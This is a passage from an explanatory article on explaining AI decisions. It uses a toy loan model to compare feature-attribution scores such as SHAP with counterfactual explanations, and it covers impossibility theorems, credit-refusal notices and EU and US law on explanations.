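# Counterfactual Paths and Tangible Explanations: Ways to Explain an AI Model Beyond Feature Attribution

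## What do people ask of a model, and what forms can the answer take?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by their decisions. One of its most popular techniques is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. An explanation can also be a change that would have led to another result, the steps towards that result, a rule, a similar case, or a concept such as "striped" used in place of the raw inputs. It can be presented as text, a chart or a physical object. Which of these helps depends a good deal on what the person wanted to know.

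### A model and a refused loan

A model can be treated as a function that takes a list of features (input variables such as income or age) and returns either a number or a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". When the output is a class, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another.

Take a lender whose model has three features: income in tens of thousands, savings in thousands, and the number of missed payments. The model computes

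score = 2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments

and the lender approves when the score is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 4 (that is, 40,000), savings of 3 (3,000) and one missed payment scores 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, so the lender refuses. The boundary runs through all the combinations that score exactly 10, and this applicant is two points short of it.

Anyone can read this formula. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the most widely used types of model, such as large collections of decision trees and deep neural networks, perform so many operations that nobody can tell a feature's role from the parameters. Many explanation methods therefore assume only black-box access. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines a black box as a predictor that one can query at will but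 whose internals are either unknown or known but uninterpretable to humans. With this access to the lender's model, an outsider could enter any incomes and savings and see the answers, but not the 2 or the 3 in the formula. The applicant has even less information, with only one application and one answer.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal, while a global one covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) treats the two as separate problems, since the reasons for one outcome need not reveal the model's whole logic. However, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that aggregating local explanations can bring one closer to a global understanding. The lender's model is small enough that its formula is already a complete global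 explanation.

### The attribution scores

An attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, which for a model like this is usually the average applicant. The average applicant has an income of 5, savings of 4 and (rounding down) no missed payments, which gives a score of 14. Each feature's attribution is its weight in the formula times the difference between the applicant's value and the average applicant's value.

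| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Savings | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Score | 8 | 14 | | −6 |

The three attributions sum to −6, which is exactly the gap between 14 and 8.

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, gives the same numbers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature switches from the average applicant's value to the actual applicant's, averaged over every order in which the features could switch. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the change is always the weight times the difference between the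 two values, whichever features have already switched. The average is therefore that same product.

Two of the six possible orders show this. If income switches first, then savings, then missed payments, the score goes from 14 to 12 to 11 to 8. In the reverse order, it goes from 14 to 11 to 10 to 8. Income lowers the score by 2 points both times, savings by 1 and the missed payment by 3. In a model with interactions between features, these amounts can change with the order, so the averaging matters. Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Three features allow eight combinations of switched and unswitched values, while thirty allow more than a billion, so SHAP software usually approximates.

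Lundberg and Lee state the linear result assuming independent features, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for that case. Income and savings tend to rise together, which violates the assumption, but this matters only for versions of the method that estimate a missing feature from the others. Filling in values from a fixed average applicant, as above, gives the same scores whether or not the features are independent.

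The choice of comparison matters more. If the same person were compared with an imaginary applicant with zeros everywhere, they would get +8 for income, +3 for savings and −3 for the missed payment, making a modest income look like a great strength. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses gender as a feature. With an all-zeros baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models are equivalent. An average baseline removes that discrepancy. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that, for linear models, an average baseline also gives the same result as comparing the applicant with many individual people and averaging the scores.

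So the applicant can learn that the missed payment counted most against their application, compared with an average application. That is a reasonable answer to "why?" but a poor answer to several other questions an applicant might ask.

### The questions

Researchers were classifying the questions people ask about software before the recent growth of explainable AI (XAI). Lim and Dey (2009) collected questions from members of the public about context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's situation, and grouped the questions into types. These included why, why not, how and what if, along with questions about the system's inputs, outputs and certainty. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) applied this scheme to machine learning and produced the XAI Question Bank, a list of prototypical questions users might ask about an AI system. Six of its categories concern how a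 model arrives at its outputs.

| Type in the bank | As the applicant might put it | Answer for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | The score was 8. Compared with an average applicant, the missed payment cost 3 points, income 2 and savings 1. |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me? | The score was 2 points short, and the missed payment alone took off 3. |
| What if | What if I had saved 1,000 more? | The score would be 9, still a refusal. |
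| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | Savings of 5,000, with everything else the same. |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave the result as it is? | Savings, anywhere below 5,000, with everything else the same. |
| How | How do you decide in general? | By the formula and the threshold of 10. |

To compile the bank, Liao and colleagues took Guidotti et al.'s taxonomy of methods, added explanations by example, and worked out which questions each method could answer. The "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" questions came directly from Lim and Dey's scheme. Matching methods to questions revealed two more types that existing methods could answer, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". Three descriptive categories, for training data, output and performance, brought the total to nine.

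They then interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. The practitioners recalled what users had asked about products they had worked on, and went through the bank's categories on cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers dropped 22 that were too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five more forms, about topics such as how the system changes over time and what a technical term means.

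Questions about why a system had made a particular prediction came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. The practitioners recalled only three what-if or how-to-be questions. This is weak evidence that users don't care about them, because few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people ask for more kinds of explanation once they know the kinds exist. One practitioner, who worked on a sales tool, described an attribution method that gave an item's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects. Her next question was "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

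Users also raise these questions when asked directly. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting medical emergencies. One participant with long experience of AI contributed twelve of them. After asking why a patient was at risk, she asked what adjustment to the patient's care might help, which is a how-to-be-that question.

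The bank is still based mostly on what designers at one company remembered, and it was not presented as complete. Two later studies tried it on people outside the industry. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while they used an image-search tool, and coded their remarks against the bank's 49 questions. They had to add 11 questions, including what a given button does, whether the system learns from the user's activity, and who is responsible for it. They also had trouble telling some existing questions apart. "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark.

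In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little or no experience of AI, among them job-seekers, retirees and care workers, to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems, either an Austrian algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of employment or a wristband that detects falls. Participants could question the researcher for half an hour before voting, and saw a shortened version of the question bank only in the second half. Many of their questions were about the deployment, including the intention behind it, its consequences, who was responsible and how someone could misuse it. Participants who perceived high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who perceived low risks tended to ask how the system worked.

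The resulting list doesn't include "why not" or "how to be that", probably in large part because of the task. Unlike the refused applicant, someone voting on a system has no decision about themselves to overturn. The question of responsibility is harder to dismiss because it came up in both studies, and no analysis of the lender's formula can answer it.

The bank has remained useful within its limits. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned it into eleven functions that a language model calls when a user types a question. One function takes a case and a desired result and returns changes to the case that would produce that result. The language model selected the right function for 86% of 462 single questions, which suggests that the question types are distinct enough for software to sort most questions.

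### Formats and media

An explanation's format is the kind of content it has. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, sort methods roughly by format, and most of the formats below have a counterpart in their survey.

- Scores give each feature a number for its contribution: −2, −1 and −3.
- A counterfactual is an altered version of the input for which the model gives a different, specified output: the same applicant with savings of 5,000 gets the loan.
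- A path is a sequence of steps from the actual input to a counterfactual: savings rise to 4,000 (score 9) and then to 5,000 (score 10).
- A rule states conditions that guarantee an output: with an income of at most 40,000, savings of at most 4,000 and at least one missed payment, the lender refuses.
- An example is another case for comparison: an earlier applicant with the same income, savings of 2,000 and one missed payment, whom the lender also refused.
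- A concept is a property people have a word for: how much does the label "zebra" on a photograph depend on the presence of stripes?

The forms of explanation overlap. Bodria and colleagues describe counterfactuals as a series of examples and have no separate entry for paths. The forms also don't match the questions one to one. Scores, a rule or a similar case can all answer "why?", and a counterfactual can answer both "why not?" and "how to be that?"

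The medium carries the explanation to the user and can be text, a chart, speech or a physical object. Colley, Väänänen and Häkkilä (2022), in *Tangible Explainable AI*, describe how attribution scores, which usually appear on a screen as bars of different lengths, could become physical objects sized by each feature's influence. For the loan, that might mean three wooden blocks, 3, 2 and 1 centimetres long, which would give the applicant the same scores as the chart. All three scores are negative, so length is enough. If one were positive, the maker would need a colour or some other marking to show that.

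Colley and colleagues also suggest physical sliders for setting the feature values, with more friction on the features that matter more. If a slider showed the new decision as the user moved it, the user could also explore what-if questions, but an on-screen slider could serve the same purpose.

The literature does not separate "format" from "medium" in this way. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, uses "format" for whether an explanation is visual, verbal or analytic, which is closer to the medium. Designers are familiar with the distinction, because they decide what to explain separately from how to present it. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. If a study compares a chart of scores with a spoken counterfactual, both the format and the medium differ, so readers cannot tell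 which one affected the results.

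## What can a feature-attribution score not tell the user?

Someone who wants the loan and reads the refused applicant's scores as a list of priorities would start with the missed payment, which is in the past. Savings come last on the list, yet another 2,000 in savings would be enough for approval. (Another 10,000 of income would do the same.)

The applicant also can't tell from a score's sign whether to raise or lower a value. Income and missed payments both have negative scores, but the applicant needs a higher income and fewer missed payments. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the result. An applicant with exactly average savings would get 0 for savings, although each extra 1,000 would still add a point.

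Someone who knew this lender's average applicant could use the attribution score to work out how much savings count. Savings have an attribution of −1 and the applicant has 1,000 less than average, so each 1,000 must be worth one point. This works because the lender's formula is linear, but most models that need explaining are nonlinear.

### Different models behind the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for richer models there is in general no way to work backwards from SHAP scores. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

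- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline, as the applicant's −3, −2 and −1 add up to −6.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. For each feature, it averages the slope of the output along that line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change.

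Suppose a second lender uses the same formula except between savings of 3,000 and 4,000, where the points first fall from 3 to 2.5 at 3,500 and then rise to 4. By linearity, the attribution for savings depends only on the points for savings. By completeness, it equals the points at 3,000 minus the points at the average of 4,000, which is still −1. Both lenders would give the applicant the same explanation, but an extra 500 in savings would raise the score at the first and lower it at the second. If a third lender matched the original formula up to 3,500 but awarded 7 points at 4,000, the attribution would become −4, even though the model had not changed near the applicant.

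Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to tell two possibilities apart, for example that the output rises with a feature near its current value, or that it falls. They look at the attribution and decide by any rule they like, including a random one. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and always rejecting scores 0 and 1, so guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method,

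specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a class of models flexible enough to change their behaviour outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks of moderate size are. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. The theorem therefore applies to recourse (whether to raise or lower a feature) and to spurious features (whether the output responds at all to, say, a watermark on an X-ray).

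Bilodeau and colleagues write that such methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing". Every rule fails on some models, but a bank's trained model may not be one of them. Training may favour simple functions, for which attributions are more informative. The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. In a family of very simple one-variable models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, then moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and compared the model's response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model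 around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The recourse half of that experiment is weaker evidence against attribution scores than it looks. It tested a rule that predicts raising a feature will raise the output whenever the feature's attribution exceeds some threshold. For the lender's linear formula, this rule tends to fail on income, because a below-average income has a negative attribution even though raising it helps. A user who considered whether their income was above or below average would do better. The experiment did not test a rule that does this, though the theorem covers it, since the theorem allows any rule.

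The alternative is to query the model at the points in question. Someone with access can enter savings of 3,500 to see whether another 500 helps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying also works for spurious features if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The tester tries random values of the feature and reports an effect only if the output moves enough. This produces no false alarms, and the chance of missing a real effect shrinks by a constant factor with each query. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. With ten features, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%.

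SHAP also queries the model many times, but it mixes in baseline values that may be far from the applicant's and reduces all the outputs to one number per feature. A direct query tests the specific inputs the question is about. The lender can easily make such queries, but the applicant usually can't.

### Similar people, opposite advice

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider any method that returns one number per feature, without requiring completeness or linearity. A method is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people don't get very different explanations. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get a good enough result with a change within their reach, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. They prove that, for any reasonable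 way of measuring the benefit to the user, there is a continuous model for which no method can be both robust and recourse sensitive.

Their example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose an automatic check accepts a photo if the person is sufficiently lighter or darker than the background. Call the difference in brightness x, and let the score be x². The user can shift x by at most 2 and needs to raise the score by at least 1.

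From x = 1, only an increase works, because moving down by 2 leads to −1, which has the same square. From x = −1, only a decrease works. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive attribution therefore has to be positive on the right and negative on the left. If it is also continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, where it gives the user no direction even though either would work. When Fokkema and colleagues ran SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods on one rejected picture, all the methods produced flat maps, and following those maps would not have changed the contrast.

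Counterfactuals have the same problem. The difference between a counterfactual and the original input is also a list of numbers, one per feature, and it points towards a better result by construction. For some models, a tiny change in the input must therefore change this list abruptly. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two nearly identical people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

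Fokkema and colleagues think that providing recourse should take priority over robustness, which seems right for a refused applicant. They also suggest offering a set of directions, since the set can change gradually even when the single best direction can't. The conflict doesn't arise for models whose accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every straight line between two accepted inputs stays inside it. The nearest counterfactual then moves smoothly with the input, as it does for the lender's formula.

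Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is a reason to prefer counterfactuals to SHAP for recourse, since counterfactuals needn't satisfy completeness and so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The other impossibility result, the conflict with robustness, is a problem for both formats.

### Credit notices that lead nowhere

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and they typically pick the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) measured how often such a list contains anything the applicant can use. They call a feature responsive if a feasible change to that feature alone would reverse the refusal.

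The researchers used three public credit datasets: home-equity credit lines (5,842 people), German credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). On each they trained several models, including logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a probability, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For every refused applicant they listed the four top-scoring features, because the US consumer finance regulator recommends giving four reasons. For one applicant refused by XGBoost, the SHAP list was late payments, credit utilisation, age and number of dependants. No change to these four features could have led to approval, but changes to monthly income or to the number of credit lines could have.

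The table gives percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset and model | Had at least one responsive feature | SHAP list named one | SHAP list named one, after removing features nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 25.3 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
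| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

In the paper's headline results for logistic regression on the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no responsive feature. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of those applicants had no responsive feature to list. Some would have needed to change two or more features together, and 22% could not have got approval by any change. The first two columns give a better comparison. In the home-equity example, SHAP found a responsive feature for a little over half of the people who had one. On the German data, it did so for almost none of them, partly because people could change only 9 of the 36 features. Removing the unchangeable features first helped a lot there, but SHAP still missed more than half of the people who could have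 got approval by changing one feature.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. A feature's score is the share of all feasible changes to it that lead to the desired result, including their knock-on effects on other features. Suppose the loan applicant's savings are currently 3 thousand and could change to any other whole number of thousands from 0 to 10. Six of those ten values (5 to 10) lead to approval, so savings score 0.6. Missed payments can't go down, so they score 0.

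Every feature on these lists was responsive in the experiments, but only because the definition requires it. The score gives modest and unrealistic changes equal weight unless someone adds a measure of effort. It also depends on the range allowed. If savings could go up to 20,000, their score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 with no change to the model or the applicant. The score doesn't show the amount needed, so an applicant who sees "savings" on the list still doesn't know that they need 5,000.

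### Are the scores right on their own terms?

The objections so far are about using attributions for recourse. Two papers from 2026 question them as measures of importance.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives examples in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters. The smallest example has two features that can each be 0 or 1.

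| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75, and reveals the features in each possible order. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25, and feature 2 then adds nothing. If feature 2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, a gain of 0.5, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

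Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They compared their top-five rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That overstates the disagreement. Mean overlap was below 0.5 on eight of the datasets, but it was about 0.7 on one and 0.84 on another. Unless guaranteeing the prediction is the right test of importance, the disagreement doesn't show that SHAP is wrong. SHAP's zero for feature 1 is a correct average of a rise and an equal fall, but it misleads anyone who reads it as "this feature doesn't matter", as most people would.

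The other critique, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. (Completeness has a different meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.) If two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and an equally good one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would have to order the two features differently for each model, so it would not be stable.

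A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable attributions in 68% of them. In its credit example, the features are income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, either feature can rank first about half the time, so the main reason given in a refusal letter could depend on the seed. The proposed remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more models and report a tie where the features can't be separated.

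Caraker and colleagues say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. One particular model refused the applicant, so the faithful explanation is the one for that model, even if retraining would have produced a different main reason. The instability is a better argument against drawing general conclusions about lending from one model's ranking than against the applicant's explanation. The theorem also deals with importance over a whole dataset, not the local scores that go into a letter.

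### In defence of attribution

The best defence of attribution is that it explains why this output differs from a typical one, which people sometimes need to know even if they can do nothing about it. As Cheon and colleagues point out, US refusal notices are also supposed to reveal discrimination and let people correct errors in their records. For both purposes, a list of responsive features can be worse than a list of SHAP scores. If the applicant's missed payment is a clerical error, they need to see it on the letter, and a responsiveness score of 0 would keep it off. The same goes for age, which nobody can change and which a lender perhaps shouldn't be using.

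This defence works better for high scores than for low ones. A large attribution to missed payments is a good reason to check the record. But an attribution of zero to age does not establish that the model does not use age, as both the two-feature example and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem show. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore vary the age directly.

Attribution can also be useful after someone has found a counterfactual. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) observe in *Aumann-SHAP* that a counterfactual lists the changes but usually not how much each one contributed to the improvement. Their method divides the difference between the original and counterfactual outputs among the changes, so the baseline is the applicant's own situation instead of an average person's. This division is trivial for the lender's formula. If the applicant raises income by 5,000 and savings by 1,000,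 each change contributes one of the two missing points.

Dividing credit among features is harder when they interact. For example, if a model computes a × b² and a counterfactual moves both a and b from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, but changing either feature alone leaves it at 0. An ordinary Shapley split gives each feature half the credit. Aumann-SHAP divides each feature's change into many small steps, treats each step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, and adds up the results for each feature. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach one third for a and two thirds for b, because the output rises faster with b when the two move together.

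On German credit data, Belahcen and Mussard compared the two ways of splitting the gain for 138 applicants with low scores and successful counterfactuals. The order of the features differed for 17 of them (12.3%). In one case with four changed features and a total gain of 0.66, the amount credited to having a checking account rose from 0.33 to 0.44, while the amount credited to credit history fell from 0.18 to 0.09. The rate of disagreement doesn't show which split is better. The result also assumes that all the features move together in small steps, but an applicant either has a checking account or doesn't. For features like that, the method has to blend the model's outputs at the two ends.

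### What the law requires

Cheon and colleagues note that explanation rules often lack clear directions on how to construct the explanation, which is partly why SHAP and LIME became standard tools for doing so. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to list the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. A letter that lists "missed payment" and "income" fits this format, but the phrase "principal reasons" doesn't by itself require the lender to tell the applicant that 2,000 more in savings would have been enough.

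European law leans further towards counterfactuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom a mobile operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court had already found this insufficient, and an expert appointed by another court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and the ranges of data that it treated as equivalent.

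The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that the explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. For profiling of this kind, it said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but it did not make this form compulsory. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which for the loan might read "with savings of 5,000, we would have approved you". A list of SHAP scores alone would not show how different data would have changed the result.

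Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. According to the text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". That phrase seems to describe a list of reasons more than a counterfactual, but it could allow either.

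It is open to dispute when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. The postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. Applicants who were refused without human involvement need Article 86 less, because the GDPR right already applies and doesn't depend on that classification.

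## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is one computed?

The idea behind counterfactual explanations, such as "with savings of 5,000, we would have approved you", is older than machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the nearest possible worlds where A is true. The nearest world where the applicant has savings of 5,000 is one with the same income and payment record. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, stresses that why-questions are usually contrastive. "Why did you refuse me?" tends to mean "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", so the answer only has to cover what separates the two outcomes.

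Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied this to automated decisions. They start from the outcome the applicant wants and look for the nearest world in which the model produces it. The resulting statement describes only the model. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, "with a birthday in January, you would have got the loan" would be a correct counterfactual, even though star signs have nothing to do with repayment. The method therefore needs no theory of how the features affect one another, but for the same reason its advice can go wrong when they do, as a later section discusses.

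### Wachter's objective

Call the applicant's features x, the altered version x′, the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the gap between the output and the target. The term d(x, x′) is the distance from the applicant's actual situation, and λ is a weight that sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's spread and add up the results:

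d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each person's value for a feature and that feature's median in the dataset. A change of 1,000 therefore counts as a smaller change in a feature that varies a lot between people.

Suppose the spreads in the lender's data are 1 for income (10,000), 4 for savings (4,000) and 1 for missed payments. Any one of three changes would raise the applicant's score from 8 to at least 10.

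| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Savings up by 2, to 5,000 | 10 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Income up by 1, to 50,000 | 10 | 1/1 = 1 |
| No missed payment | 11 | 1/1 = 1 |

The change in savings scores best because it is half the size of the others under the objective. The third change is impossible, but the objective doesn't rule it out, so someone has to add a constraint that does.

The weight λ determines how close the score gets to the target. If only savings change, by s thousand, the objective is λ(2 − s)² + s/4, which is smallest at s = 2 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 0.05 that value is negative, so the best option is to change nothing. With λ = 0.1 savings rise by 0.75 and the score is 8.75, which is still a refusal. With λ = 1 the score is 9.875, and with λ = 10 it is 9.9875. The score never reaches 10, because close to the target a further increase in savings adds more to the distance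 term than it removes from the squared term. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. A lender with a hard threshold would also have to aim slightly above 10 or round up.

### Why the distance matters so much

Without the division by spread, the result would depend on the units. A savings increase of 2 (thousand) would count as a distance of 2, but the same increase recorded in tens of thousands would count as 0.2. With the original units, the closest counterfactual would remove two-thirds of a missed payment, at a distance of 0.67.

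The nearest counterfactual also depends on whether the distance adds absolute or squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest counterfactual would raise income by about 1,400 and savings by about 1,100, and remove a fifth of a missed payment. With absolute values, it changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit of scaled change, which is much easier to explain in a letter.

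Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problems with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade-point average, entrance-exam score and race (coded 0 for white and 1 for black). They then looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactuals included race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the grade-point average became 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. When they instead measured distance as absolute changes divided by the MAD, the grade-point averages did not change, and the exam scores moved to between 32 and 36.

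For both black students, the final counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The same model produced counterfactuals for the white students that didn't change their race. A counterfactual that changes a protected feature therefore shows that the feature matters, but we can't conclude anything about the feature if it stays the same.

### What makes a counterfactual good?

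Later researchers found that a correct output and a short distance were not enough. These are the usual criteria, applied to the loan:

- Validity: the model really gives the desired output. Savings of 5,000 are valid, while savings of 4,500 give 9.5 and are not.
- Proximity: the change is small, by a distance such as Wachter's.
- Sparsity: few features change. Another 1,000 in savings and 5,000 in income would also give a score of 10, but the applicant would have to do two things.
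- Plausibility: the altered case resembles cases that occur in the data. An applicant with no income, savings of 13,000 and one missed payment also scores 10, but the lender may never have had one.
- Actionability: the person could make the change. This excludes the missed payment.
- Diversity: if the lender gives several counterfactuals, they differ from one another. Savings of 5,000 or an income of 50,000 is a more useful pair than savings of 5,000 or 5,100.

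Proximity and plausibility conflict because the nearest counterfactual sits just across the decision boundary, where there may be few real cases. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) measures plausibility as density. Its method, PPCEF, first trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how densely the real cases of a class cluster around any point. It then looks for a nearby counterfactual where the density for the desired class is at least the median for the training data.

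On law-school data with a logistic regression, every PPCEF counterfactual met that standard, at an average distance of 0.37. An earlier method by Artelt and Hammer had a shorter average distance, 0.20, but only 40% of its counterfactuals met the standard. Wachter's method did worse than PPCEF on both measures, with an average distance of 0.45 and 39% meeting the standard, so a more distant counterfactual is not necessarily more plausible. The standard is strict because its threshold is a median. About half of the real training cases would fail it, so a counterfactual that fails is not necessarily unrealistic.

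There is no formula for how much extra distance to accept in return for a more plausible counterfactual. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity in one loss and lets the user weight each one. It uses a simpler measure of plausibility, the average distance to the nearest few real cases. A refused applicant is unlikely to have a view on these weights, so in practice the lender would choose them and thereby determine which advice the applicant gets.

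### Several counterfactuals at once

Wachter and colleagues suggested getting alternatives by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different results. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, asks for variety directly. It chooses all the counterfactuals together to minimise

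average validity loss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × det(K)

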